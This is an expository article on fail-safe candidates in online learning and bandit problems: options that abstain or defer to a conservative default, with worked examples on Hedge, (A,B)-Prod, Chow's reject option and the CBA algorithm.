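# Fail-safe candidates: sequential decision procedures that can abstain or defer to a conservative default

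## What a fail-safe candidate is

A sequential decision procedure is an algorithm that makes many decisions in a row and uses the results of earlier ones to make later ones. Often it makes each decision by picking a policy from a list, most of them learned from data. A fail-safe candidate is an extra policy on that list that does nothing, repeats established practice or passes the decision to a trusted person. Before any learning takes place, its designer can say how badly it might turn out. Versions of the idea go back to cheque-reading machines in the 1950s, and researchers now study it in online learning, bandit problems, language models and reinforcement learning.

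For example, a clinic that treats high blood pressure might have ten learned policies, which are programs that map a patient's record to one of several drugs, and the written protocol its doctors used before they had the software. Each patient is one round. These eleven options are the candidates (papers on online learning call them experts), and the selector is the program that decides which candidate to follow for each patient. At the follow-up visit, the clinic scores the result between 0 and 1. This score is the reward, and the loss is 1 minus the reward.

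Regret is how much worse the selector did in total than some comparator, so it depends heavily on which comparator is used. Suppose policy 3 earns 0.8 on each of 500 patients under sixty and 0.5 on each of 500 older ones, while the protocol earns 0.6 on everybody and no other candidate beats these two on either group. Policy 3 then totals 650 and the protocol 600, and choosing the better of the two for each patient would total 700. A selector that totals 620 has a regret of 30 against the best single candidate, 80 against the best choice for each patient, and −20 against the protocol. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) measures its algorithms against the best single expert. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) uses the harder standard, the better available action on every input. With either comparator, the usual aim is sublinear regret, which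 means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds and the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

How fast a selector can learn depends on what it sees after each round. A weather service that combines ten forecasters gets full feedback, because it can score all ten at the end of the day, whichever one it followed. The clinic sees how the patient did on one drug but not how the same patient would have done on another. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats this missing information as the main obstacle to learning treatment rules. Seeing only the result of the action taken is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines that a gambler has to play to learn anything about. Under bandit feedback, a fail-safe not only earns a modest reward but also provides little information. When the clinic puts a patient on the protocol, it learns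 nothing about the learned policies, except those that would have recommended the same drug.

The environment can also be stochastic or adversarial. In a stochastic environment, patients arrive as independent draws from one unchanging population, so last year's results are a guide to next year's. In an adversarial environment, the theory makes no such assumption, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove bounds that hold for every possible sequence of outcomes. The adversarial model can be right even when nobody at the clinic is hostile, because a change in the referral rules is enough to make past results an unreliable guide. Adversaries also vary in strength. Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues (2024), in *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice*, assume that all rewards are fixed before the first round, so the learner's actions cannot change them. This assumption would not suit a clinic whose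 treatments affect which patients come back.

### Four conditions

A candidate is a fail-safe if it meets four conditions:

1. The selector can choose it in every round.
2. The designer knows its loss before the first round, per round or on average, or at least knows an upper limit well short of the worst that could happen.
3. That figure does not rest on the learned candidates or on the data behind them.
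4. The selector can go back to it at any moment without first gathering evidence.

The fixed policy that such a candidate plays is the default, or baseline.

Availability is harder to guarantee when the fallback is a person. If the clinic names its consultant cardiologist and she answers the telephone only in working hours, the selector has no fallback at three in the morning, when one may be needed most. Such gaps also complicate the measurement of performance. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) points out that comparing an algorithm with the best fixed expert is no longer reasonable once experts miss some of the rounds.

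The loss from an action is harder to know than it looks, because it depends on the situation. A driver at the kerb who chooses "stop" loses a few minutes, but the same choice on a motorway may kill several people. "Stop" is therefore a fail-safe for a car waiting to pull out, but for a car already in traffic it is one only if the designer can limit the harm from stopping in every state the car may reach. Similarly, in the clinic, "prescribe nothing" is nearly harmless for a patient with mildly raised blood pressure but dangerous for one in a hypertensive crisis. Liaw and Plaut exclude such cases by assuming that abstaining earns exactly 0 on every possible input.

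The backup has to fail in different cases from the policies it backs up. Suppose the clinic replaces the protocol with an eleventh learned policy that cautiously recommends the lowest dose past patients responded to. The clinic estimates that this policy fails one patient in fifty, using the same records that trained the other ten. If those records contain few people with kidney disease, the ten policies and the estimate are wrong for the same patients. Following whatever most of the ten policies agree on has the same defect.

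A sound default may still not be ready when the selector switches to it. Doctors adjust the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using the patient's recent blood tests. A patient who has spent six months on another drug has no such tests, so someone must collect them before the dosing rule is dependable. The same problem arises with any base learner, which is a candidate that is itself a learning algorithm. It improves only with the data it receives, so it makes no progress while the selector follows something else. The condition also restricts the selector. As Liaw and Plaut observe, standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. Doing so wastes the advantage of having one action whose value is known without a trial.

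A fail-safe does not have to be good. In the example above, a clinic that always followed the protocol would score 50 points lower than it would with policy 3. But if the clinic keeps the protocol as a candidate, a suitable selector cannot end far below 600, however poor the ten learned policies are.

### The forms it takes

The simplest fail-safe is an action whose reward is always 0. Pasteris and colleagues give the learner a set of ordinary actions with rewards between −1 and 1, plus the option to abstain, which earns a reward of 0 in every round, like declining to bet. Abstaining is useful only because the other rewards can be positive or negative. On the clinic's scale from 0 to 1, an option worth 0 would be the worst available and would protect nobody. The clinic would have to rescale its rewards so that negative numbers stood for patients who ended up worse off than without treatment.

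In other settings, declining has a fixed cost. For example, a sorting machine that cannot read an envelope sends it to a clerk, whose time costs the same whatever is written on the envelope.

The clinic's protocol is a baseline policy with a known average reward of 0.6 per patient. Knowing an average is weaker than knowing that the reward is always zero, because the next patient on the protocol may do badly. Any guarantee based on the 0.6 therefore applies only to totals over many patients. Liaw and Plaut review earlier work on safe fallback actions and find that it generally also requires a known limit on the damage from a single round and a known margin by which the baseline exceeds the required standard.

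A mentor is a trusted decision-maker whom the selector can ask what to do in the current situation. The mentor's loss is often impossible to quantify. In that case, the theory measures losses relative to the mentor's decisions.

Sawarni and colleagues combine these forms. Their policies learn from a fixed set of past records, with no rounds, and for each patient they treat, withhold treatment or abstain. The reward for abstaining is the average of the two possible outcomes plus a small bonus *p*, which represents the benefit of handing the case to an expert or a safe default. With *p* = 0.05, abstaining beats both options for any patient whose expected outcomes under treatment and no treatment differ by less than 0.10. Its largest shortfall against the better option is 0.45, when one option is certain to succeed and the other certain to fail. This limit assumes a hypothetical expert, and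 doesn't apply if the doctor who actually receives the case does worse than a coin toss between the two options plus 0.05.

### Chow's reject option

The fixed-cost form is also the oldest. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on cheques and other business documents. His paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), gives the machine one decision for each possible character, plus the decision to reject. Each decision has a weight for its consequences, and a reject has a higher weight than a correct reading but a lower weight than a mistake.

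For each printed mark, the machine scores each character by taking the expected weight of reading the mark as that character and subtracting the expected weight of rejecting it. Rejecting therefore scores zero. The machine chooses the option with the lowest score. Its overall risk equals the risk of rejecting everything, which Chow writes as R₀, plus the lowest score averaged over all marks by how often each occurs. Because rejecting is always an option, the lowest score is never positive, so the overall risk never exceeds R₀.

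Chow's later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reduces the rule to a single threshold. Let a correct reading have a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a reject a loss of *t*. If the machine gives 85 percent probability to a 7, reading it as a 7 has an expected loss of 0.15, so with *t* = 0.10 the machine should reject. In general it rejects whenever the probability of its best guess falls below 1 − *t*, and its error rate then stays at or below *t*. With *n* possible characters, the best guess is right with probability at least 1/*n*, so the machine never rejects once *t* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, which is one half for two characters. Sawarni and colleagues and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* trace the reject option to this 1970 paper, although Chow's 1957 paper already included a reject decision with its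 own weight.

Chow assumed that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how noise distorts it, though he admitted that realistic noise statistics are hard to get. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the probabilities contain estimation errors. The loss from a reject is still *t*, but the machine may misjudge when to reject. For example, if it assigns a high probability to the wrong digit for a smudged 7, it will not reject it. A sequential procedure can use the outcomes of its earlier choices to move towards the fail-safe when the learned candidates do badly.

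### Two meanings of "abstain"

Online learning has a second tradition of abstaining, which offers no protection of this kind. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) combines experts that are competent only some of the time. Its example is sorting news articles into categories with one expert per word, on the order of 100,000 in all. Each expert predicts when its word appears in the article and otherwise abstains. The paper calls these experts "specialists" and describes them as awake when they predict and asleep when they abstain; other papers call them "sleeping experts". Only the awake specialists determine the combined prediction, while those asleep suffer no loss and keep their weight.

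Suppose the clinic has three candidates, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A patient with kidney disease arrives, and the candidate with weight 0.5 makes no recommendation. The candidate with weight 0.3 gives drug A a probability of 0.9 and drug B 0.1. The candidate with weight 0.2 gives drug A a probability of 0.4. The next step depends on what "no recommendation" means.

| The candidate with weight 0.5 | Drug A | Drug B | Nothing |
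|---|---|---|---|
| is asleep | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| votes for doing nothing | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If the candidate is asleep, the patient certainly gets a drug, because the decision falls to the other two candidates, whose combined weight is less than most people would want behind a decision about a kidney patient. If the candidate votes for doing nothing, the patient is left alone with probability one half.

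If A proves to be the right drug, the basic rule of Freund and colleagues multiplies each awake candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to A, then divides by the combined 0.70. The awake weights become about 0.386 and 0.114, which still add up to 0.5, and the sleeper's weight stays the same. Pretending that the sleeper predicted exactly what the group predicted gives the same result. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick" and attributes it to Chernov and Vovk. Half the weight on the sleeper's 0.70 and half on the others' 0.70 still gives 0.70, so a sleeping expert doesn't change the combined prediction and cannot hold the others back.

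Abstaining also assumes that another predictor will answer. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) assumes that at least one expert is awake in every round, and so does *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), which wakes specialised forecasters only when they are expected to perform well. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) covers the case where nothing else supplies a prediction by having the learner output a fixed label. This keeps the algorithm well defined, but the label's accuracy is unknown, so this default is not a fail-safe.

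The guarantee for specialists has the same gap. Freund and colleagues compare their algorithm with the best fixed mixture of specialists, rescaled in each round to those awake, rather than with the best single expert, since perhaps no specialist is awake all the time. If the awake specialists' share of that mixture is always *U*, then under the logarithmic loss they start from, the algorithm's total loss exceeds the mixture's by at most *D*/*U*, where *D* measures how far the mixture lies from the starting weights. This holds even against an adversary that picks the outcome after seeing the prediction. But if every specialist awake for kidney patients gives bad advice, so does every mixture, and those patients do badly even though the bound holds.

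In the procedure of Pasteris and colleagues, a specialist outside its area votes for abstaining instead of staying silent, and abstaining is an action the learner can take. They also notice that low confidence can mean either that the predictor rates every action as bad or that it cannot tell which is best. Silence is sensible in the second case, since other predictors may have better information, but it is a poor response when the predictor predicts that every drug on the list would harm this patient. Strictly speaking, the fail-safe candidate is the one that votes for doing nothing in every round. A specialist that does so for some patients is a learned candidate using the same safe action.

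### Clashing terms

Like "abstain", the words "baseline" and "safe" can mean different things in different places. Liaw and Plaut use "baseline policy" for the learned policy, which can cause a catastrophe on unfamiliar inputs, and their fail-safe is the option to abstain from following it. In their review of related work, however, the baseline policy is the safe fallback. Sawarni and colleagues use "safe" for a kind of regret that counts the bonus for abstaining. They also discuss safe policy improvement, where the "safe" policy is the existing one that a new policy should beat with high probability. When either word appears in a new paper, it helps to look for the part whose value the designer could have written down before training began.

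## A weighted vote with one safe expert

Suppose the weather service with ten learned forecasters adds an eleventh that always predicts the historical average for the date. The service knows from its archives roughly how large this forecaster's errors tend to be. Because the service has full feedback, it needs no special rule to benefit from the historical average. It can give all eleven forecasters a vote, reduce the weight of those that do badly, and rely on a standard guarantee from online learning.

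### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, which some papers call exponential weights, is the usual way to run such a vote. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, describe it for losses between 0 and 1. A candidate whose total loss so far is *L* has weight e^(−*ηL*), where the learning rate *η* sets how quickly the weight falls as losses add up. With *η* = 0.044, a candidate that has lost 100 more than another has about one eightieth of the other's weight. The selector divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get a probability, then follows one candidate chosen at random with these probabilities. Its expected loss for the round is the weighted average of the candidates' losses.

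The guarantee comes from following the sum of the weights. With *N* candidates, the sum starts at *N*. A round in which the selector has an expected loss of *ℓ* multiplies it by at most e^(−*ηℓ* + *η*²/8), a step that uses a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. After *T* rounds, the sum is therefore at most *N* · e^(−*ηL* + *η*²*T*/8), where *L* is now the selector's own total. But the sum cannot be smaller than any single weight in it, and candidate *i* has the weight e^(−*ηLᵢ*). Comparing the two, taking logarithms and dividing by *η* gives

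*L* ≤ *Lᵢ* + (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

The last two terms are equal when *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), and their sum is then √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

The argument works for any candidate *i*, and the losses of the others don't appear in the resulting bound. The bound therefore holds against the fail-safe as well as the best candidate, however bad the other candidates are, which is why including a fail-safe protects the selector.

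Suppose each of the ten learned forecasters loses 0.5 a round and the fail-safe, the historical average, loses 0.3, over 10,000 rounds. Without the fail-safe, every weighting of the ten loses 5,000. With it, the selector loses at most 3,000 plus √(10,000 × ln 11 / 2), or about 3,110. The selector's actual loss is about 3,055, which is below the bound because the losses in this example never vary. The fail-safe's weight passes one half after about 260 rounds.

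Adding an eleventh candidate raises the regret bound only from about 107 to about 110. If the service had 1,000 useless forecasters instead of ten, the bound against the fail-safe would be only about 186, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The selector never uses the figure 0.3. If the climate changed and the historical average began to lose 0.6 a round, the selector would follow the same steps and the bound would still hold. Hedge guarantees only that the selector will not do much worse than the fail-safe actually did. To turn this into a limit on the total loss, the designer has to know how much the fail-safe can lose, which is why the second of the four conditions matters.

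### Falling behind by the square root of *T*

A shortfall of 110 in 10,000 rounds is small for a weather service, but it may be too much for a hospital or pension fund that already has a working procedure and would have to explain why the new system did worse. The bound also grows with the square root of *T*, so it reaches about 1,100 over a million rounds.

If the environment is stochastic and one candidate is clearly the best, regret need not keep growing with the number of rounds. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that Hedge with a learning rate of 2√(ln *N* / *t*) in round *t* has an expected regret of at most (4 ln *N* + 25)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the average losses of the best candidate and the runner-up. For eleven candidates and a gap of 0.2, the bound is about 173 for any number of rounds. With a fixed learning rate tuned to *T*, Hedge's regret can grow with √*T* even on easy data.

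In an adversarial environment, Hedge can fall behind a default that is no worse than any other expert. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two experts that take turns being right. For the weather service, suppose five forecasters lose 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, the other five do the reverse, and the historical average always loses 0.5. After 10,000 rounds, all eleven have a total loss of 5,000. But after each odd round, Hedge moves a little weight to the five forecasters that have just done well and are about to do badly. It loses 0.5 in every odd round and about 0.51 in every even one, so it finishes about 50 behind the default. Over a million rounds, it would finish about 500 behind.

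Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any selector whose split between two experts depends only on the difference between their totals. Suppose one expert is always right. To follow that expert, the selector must raise the expert's weight from one half or less to two thirds within some number of rounds, *ρ*, and it loses at least *ρ*/3 while doing so. In at least one of those rounds, the weight must rise by 1/(6*ρ*) or more. An adversary can bring the totals to that point and then alternate which expert is right, so that the extra weight is always on the wrong one. The selector then loses at least 1/(6*ρ*) in every pair of rounds. A faster selector has a smaller *ρ* and therefore makes a larger jump, so the product of its regret to the best expert and its regret to the average is at least of order *T*.

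Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces the bound on regret against the average of the experts but raises the bound against the best one. With *η* = 0.001, ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the paper's bounds are 10 against the average and about 2,300 against the best expert.

### Keeping the default's weight fixed

The solution is to update each learned candidate's weight based on how it did compared with the default in that round. Even-Dar and colleagues do this in D-Prod, an algorithm they describe as adding a "safety net" to online learning. *Exploiting easy data in online optimization* (Sani, Neu and Lazaric, 2014) turns it into a general method for combining two candidates, called (A,B)-Prod.

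The paper's vocabulary is confusing for a reader looking for a fail-safe, because the abstract calls *A* "safe" but *B* gets the stronger protection. *A* is a learning algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee. *B* is the "benchmark", which in the paper's main examples is an opportunistic strategy, such as always copying the expert with the best record so far. Here the default is *B*, and *A* can be Hedge running over the ten learned forecasters.

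The algorithm has three steps:

1. Give the default a weight of 1 − *η*, which never changes, and give *A* a starting weight of *η*.
2. In each round, follow *A* with a probability equal to its share of the combined weight. Otherwise follow the default.
3. After the round, subtract *A*'s loss from the default's loss to get *δ*, and multiply *A*'s weight by 1 + *ηδ*.

If *η* = 0.015, *A*'s weight grows by 0.3 percent when its loss is 0.2 lower than the default's and shrinks by 0.3 percent when its loss is 0.2 higher.

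To see why the regret to the default stays constant, write *s* for *A*'s share of the weight in some round. The selector's expected loss in that round is the default's loss minus *sδ*, so *sδ* is what it gains on the default, and a negative value is a loss. The update multiplies the combined weight by exactly 1 + *ηsδ*. Since ln(1 + *x*) is never more than *x*, the logarithm of the combined weight after *T* rounds is at most *η* times the selector's total gain. The combined weight started at 1 and can never fall below 1 − *η*, because the default's part doesn't change and *A*'s part stays positive. The total gain is therefore at least ln(1 − *η*)/*η*, which means that

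regret to the default ≤ −ln(1 − *η*)/*η*.

This is at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for any learning rate up to one half, and it approaches 1 as the learning rate shrinks. It does not depend on *T*, on the number of learned candidates or on how bad they are. The selector is like an investor who puts a small stake *η* on the learned candidate and holds the rest in cash, and so can lose at most *η*.

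Comparing the combined weight with *A*'s weight alone gives the second half of the guarantee. The logarithm of 1 + *x* is at least *x* − *x*² when *x* is no less than −1/2, and the same steps lead to

regret to *A* ≤ *η* · (sum of *δ*² over all rounds) + ln(1/*η*)/*η*.

For 10,000 rounds, Sani and colleagues would set *η* to ½√(ln 10,000 / 10,000), or about 0.015. The selector then loses at most about 1.01 units more than the default. It loses at most about 430 more than *A*, since the first term is at most 152 and the second is 276. If *A* is Hedge over ten forecasters, its own regret of up to 107 is added to this, so the selector may finish about 535 behind the best forecaster.

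(A,B)-Prod differs from Hedge when a learned candidate beats the default by *δ* in one round and trails it by *δ* in the next. Under Hedge, the two updates cancel exactly. Under (A,B)-Prod, the candidate's weight is multiplied by (1 + *ηδ*)(1 − *ηδ*) = 1 − *η*²*δ*², which is slightly less than 1. A candidate that alternates between 1 better and 1 worse than the default for 10,000 rounds loses about two thirds of its starting weight, so the selector relies on it less even though it was never worse overall.

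The older algorithm Prod, introduced in *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2007), also multiplies weights in this way, but it uses each expert's own loss. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) restates its guarantee as a regret to any expert of at most (ln *N*)/*η* plus *η* times the sum of that expert's squared losses. If every loss is measured relative to the default, the default's loss is always zero, so the second term is zero in the bound for the default. If the default starts with weight *w* instead of 1/*N*, the first term becomes ln(1/*w*)/*η*, and setting *w* to 1 − *η* gives the constant.

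Working through the updates for the weather service over 10,000 rounds, with *A* as Hedge over the ten learned forecasters, gives these total losses:

| Loss per round | Hedge over all eleven | (A,B)-Prod |
|---|---|---|
| Default 0.3, all ten learned forecasters 0.5 | 3,055 | 3,001 |
| Default 0.5, two groups of five swapping between 0 and 1 | 5,050 | 5,001 |
| One learned forecaster 0.3, the default and the other nine 0.5 | 3,055 | 3,330 |

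In the third case, where the default is mediocre and one learned forecaster is good, (A,B)-Prod takes more than 1,600 rounds to give *A* half the weight. A designer who expects the learned candidates to be much better than the default should probably use Hedge and accept the risk of a shortfall.

Sani and colleagues tested how much the update matters by comparing (A,B)-Prod with a variant that uses exponential weights. They used four artificial loss sequences of 2,000 rounds, each with two experts. On two of the sequences, the benchmark had constant regret while the learning algorithm's regret grew with √*T*. There, (A,B)-Prod's regret rose briefly and then settled at the benchmark's level, while the exponential variant did about as badly as the learning algorithm. Both versions did well on the other two. Other researchers had designed the sequences by hand to separate algorithms of this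 kind, so the test confirms the theory but gives little idea of how often the difference would matter on real data.

### The price and how to lower it

Some extra regret to the learned candidates is unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any selector with regret of order √*T* to the best expert also has regret of order √*T* to the average of the experts on some sequences. If a selector's regret to the average is constant, its regret to the best expert must therefore grow somewhat faster than √*T*. The bound for (A,B)-Prod grows with √(*T* ln *T*), which is little more than necessary.

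Knowing the default's loss in advance can reduce the regret to *A*. Sani and colleagues base the learning rate on *C*, an upper limit on the default's total loss, and bound the regret to *A* by 2√(*C* ln *C*). This formula is looser than the calculation above and gives 607 for *C* = 10,000. If the designer is sure that the default will lose no more than 3,000, it gives 310. Sani and colleagues note that such a limit is rarely available, and they offer a version that adjusts its learning rate as it runs. The designer of a fail-safe, however, often does know such a limit.

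Phased Aggression, the other algorithm from Even-Dar and colleagues, keeps its regret to the default constant by taking larger risks only after it has made gains to offset them. Let *R* be the regret bound of the learning algorithm, 107 in the example. The selector first gives the algorithm a weight of 1/*R*, so that if the algorithm falls *R* behind the default, the selector falls only 1 behind. Once the best learned candidate is 2*R* ahead of the default, the algorithm must be at least *R* ahead, and the selector has gained at least 1. The selector then restarts the algorithm with double the weight. It can now lose 2, but it has already gained at least 1. In the next phase it can lose 4 but has gained at least 3, so it never finishes more than 1 behind the default. Its regret to the best learned candidate is at most 2*R*(log₂ *R* + 1), or about 1,660, roughly three times the figure for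 (A,B)-Prod.

None of these results includes a penalty for switching candidates, although moving between the default and a learned policy may mean retraining staff or moving stock. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, add a fixed penalty for each switch and still get essentially zero regret to one base expert, provided the losses are fixed before the first round. One of their examples is a memory cache with room for *k* pages, where an algorithm chooses which pages to drop. The base expert is an algorithm whose number of failed look-ups is at most about 2 ln *k* times the lowest possible. Their selector keeps that guarantee, and over any long stretch of requests it also does nearly as well as the best fixed set of pages. Although this default is itself an algorithm, it still counts as a fail-safe because its limit on failed look-ups is proven for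 every possible sequence of requests.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, March 2026) proposed COMPASS-Hedge, which also learns quickly in stochastic environments. It doesn't need to know *T*, the gap Δ or which kind of environment it is in. Like Phased Aggression, it starts close to the default and moves away as evidence against it builds up, but it estimates the necessary budget from the losses it sees. Its regret to the default is of order (ln *T*)². The paper describes this as constant up to logarithmic factors, but for 10,000 rounds (ln *T*)² is 85, not much less than √*T*, which is 100. The advantage becomes clear only in long runs. For a million rounds, the two figures are 191 and 1,000. If the environment can react to the selector's choices, the theorem also requires the total size of those reactions to be at most of order √*T*.

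The constant in these guarantees limits expected loss. A selector that picks candidates at random can be unlucky, and keeping its actual running total of losses close to the default's at every moment is harder. The weather service can avoid this randomness by issuing the weighted average of the forecast temperatures. Under the usual ways of scoring forecasts, this average has a loss no higher than the expected loss of a random pick.

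### When the selector sees only one result

The clinic cannot run Hedge unmodified because it has only bandit feedback. Bandit versions of the weighted vote, such as EXP4, estimate the unobserved losses and still keep the regret to every candidate at order √*T*, but this guarantee does not ensure constant regret to the default.

(A,B)-Prod needs only the losses of *A* and the default in each round. Sani and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the selector follows one option and can also observe a second. They left open what happens when it sees only the option it follows. If the default's loss is known in advance, the selector knows both losses whenever it follows *A*. When it follows the default, it learns nothing about *A*, and this happens in nearly all the early rounds because *A* starts with a share of only 1.5 percent.

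Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, shows that no algorithm can avoid this. If a selector's worst-case regret to one arm (an action in a bandit problem) is *B*, its worst-case regret to some other arm is at least of order *TK*/*B*, where *K* is the number of arms. When *B* is a constant, the regret to every other arm grows in proportion to *T*, so in the worst case the selector never learns to use a better arm.

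The reason is the cost of finding out. Suppose the clinic has one new drug, which is on average either *ε* better or *ε* worse than the protocol. Telling the two cases apart takes about 1/*ε*² patients, because individual results are noisy. If the drug is worse, each of those patients costs *ε*, so the test costs about 1/*ε* in total. A clinic that may lose at most *B* compared with the protocol can therefore detect only differences larger than about 1/*B*. If the drug is in fact better by 1/*B*, the clinic stays with the protocol and gives up *T*/*B*. For 10,000 patients, this gives roughly the following:

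| Permitted loss against the protocol | Smallest difference it can detect | Possible loss against the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

These figures show only the scale, since the constants in Lattimore's theorem are large. Even so, they differ sharply from those for full feedback, where a permitted loss of about 1 went with a possible loss of 430. Several new drugs make the tradeoff worse, because the losses from testing all of them must fit within the same permitted loss.

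Knowing exactly how good the default is doesn't help. In Lattimore's proof, the favoured arm has an average reward of one half in every environment that the selector has to tell apart, and all the uncertainty is about the other arms. His results apply to the worst case, so a clinic may do better if it has good reason to believe that the new drug is either much better than the protocol or not worth having.

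There is one exception, when the default picks its action at random and gives every action a probability of at least *p*. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, for example, plays each move a third of the time. Following such a default also produces data about all the alternatives. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use a bandit version of Phased Aggression to get a regret of at most 1 to the default and, up to logarithmic factors, √*T*/*p* to the best action. They also prove that the second figure must grow at least in proportion to √(*T*/*p*) as *p* shrinks, and Lattimore's result rules out *p* = 0.

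The constants in the bound are also large. With three actions, *p* = 1/3 and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm may go through ten phases, and the proof's regret bound is almost 900 for most of them. The total is over 8,000, but no selector could lose more than 10,000, so the guarantee becomes useful only in much longer runs.

A clinic's default could qualify if it chose at random between two standard treatments, as in a clinical trial, but not if it named a single drug for each kind of patient. Müller and colleagues note that their method still works when the default leaves some actions out, but it is then compared only with the best action the default uses. The clinic could learn which of the two treatments is better at almost no risk relative to its default, but it would learn nothing about a third treatment.

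## Abstention as an action of known value

Lattimore's result rules out constant regret to the default under bandit feedback, but not regret of order √*T*. Pasteris and colleagues achieve regret of this order with an algorithm called CBA (confidence-rated bandits with abstentions), in a setting where abstaining always earns 0.

The clinic has no such option, because an untreated patient may get better or worse, but a music service does. Suppose it shows each visitor a jazz playlist, a rock playlist or nothing. A playlist earns up to 1 if the visitor likes it and loses up to 1 if it annoys them, while showing nothing earns 0. The service gets bandit feedback, has two actions besides abstaining (*K* = 2), and expects *T* = 100,000 visitors.

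### How CBA works

Each expert gives each playlist a probability, and these may add up to less than 1. Their sum is the expert's confidence, and the expert assigns the remainder to showing nothing. CBA keeps a weight for each expert, but unlike Hedge it doesn't divide the weights by their total. To get the probability of showing a playlist, it multiplies each expert's probability for that playlist by the expert's weight and adds up the results. The remaining probability goes to showing nothing. If all the weights are low, CBA mostly abstains, so the list of candidates doesn't need one that always abstains.

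Each round has five steps:

1. Multiply each expert's confidence by its weight and add up the products.
2. If the sum is more than 1, reduce the weights until it is exactly 1. This step is called projection.
3. Draw an action at random with the resulting probabilities.
4. Use the visitor's reaction to estimate the reward of each playlist.
5. Raise or lower each expert's weight according to the estimated reward of its advice.

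Suppose three experts have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For the next visitor, the first votes for showing nothing, the second gives jazz a probability of 0.5 and the third gives rock 0.5. The weighted confidences are 0, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 0.5, so no projection is needed. The selector shows jazz with probability 0.3, rock with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.5.

For a different visitor, the first two experts might be fully confident and the third half confident. The weighted sum would then be 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6, which is too large for a probability. CBA multiplies each weight by e^(−*λc*), where *c* is the expert's confidence, and searches for the *λ* that brings the sum down to 1. Here *λ* is about 0.505, so the fully confident experts keep 60 percent of their weight and the half-confident one keeps 78 percent. An expert with no confidence would keep all of it.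 (The published pseudocode tests whether the unweighted confidences exceed 1, but the derivation requires the weighted sum.)

To estimate rewards, CBA gives the playlist it showed a value of 1 − (1 − *r*)/*s*, where *r* is the observed reward and *s* was the probability of showing that playlist. It gives every other playlist a value of 1, the highest possible reward. If the first visitor above gets jazz and the reward is −0.4, the estimate for jazz is 1 − 1.4/0.3, or about −3.67, and the estimate for rock is 1. The estimates are correct on average. Jazz gets −3.67 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, which averages to its true reward of −0.4. The formula also keeps every estimate at or below 1, so a single lucky result cannot multiply an expert's weight many times over.

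The update multiplies each expert's weight by e^(*ηg*), where *g* is the sum over playlists of the estimated reward times the probability the expert gave that playlist. With *η* = 0.01, the second expert's weight falls from 0.600 to 0.589 and the third's rises from 0.400 to 0.402. The first expert's weight stays at 0.8.

When the selector shows nothing, both estimates are 1, and the weight of every expert that recommended a playlist rises slightly. This rise compensates for the lack of information from abstaining. Over a long run of abstentions, the weights keep rising until the selector tries a playlist again. CBA therefore keeps testing the experts from time to time even if all of them are harmful, and its guarantee relative to the fail-safe has to allow for the losses from these tests.

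### The theorem and the zero comparator

CBA's guarantee compares it with any fixed list of weights *u*, one for each expert, as long as the weighted confidences never add up to more than 1 in any round. Let *ρ*(*u*) be the total expected reward from following those weights throughout. The guarantee also uses a measure of how far *u* lies from a list of weights *w*, called the unnormalised relative entropy:

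Δ(*u*, *w*) = Σ *uᵢ* ln(*uᵢ*/*wᵢ*) − Σ *uᵢ* + Σ *wᵢ*.

The main theorem of Pasteris and colleagues is that, for starting weights *w*₁ and any learning rate *η* between 0 and 1,

expected total reward ≥ *ρ*(*u*) − Δ(*u*, *w*₁)/*η* − *η*(12*K* + 2)*T*.

The proof tracks the distance from *u* to the current weights. Projection never increases this distance, because *u* meets the limit on weighted confidence. The update reduces it, on average, by at least *η* times the amount by which *u*'s reward exceeds the selector's in that round, minus *η*²(12*K* + 2) to account for noise in the estimates. The distance starts at Δ(*u*, *w*₁) and cannot fall below zero, which limits how far *u*'s total reward can exceed the selector's.

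To get the fail-safe guarantee, set every weight in *u* to zero. This comparator shows nothing to anybody, so *ρ*(*u*) = 0. The first two sums in the distance are also zero, which leaves only the total of the starting weights. If the designer makes this total 1, the theorem becomes

expected total reward ≥ −1/*η* − *η*(12*K* + 2)*T*.

The two terms are equal when *η* = 1/√((12*K* + 2)*T*), and the bound is then −2√((12*K* + 2)*T*).

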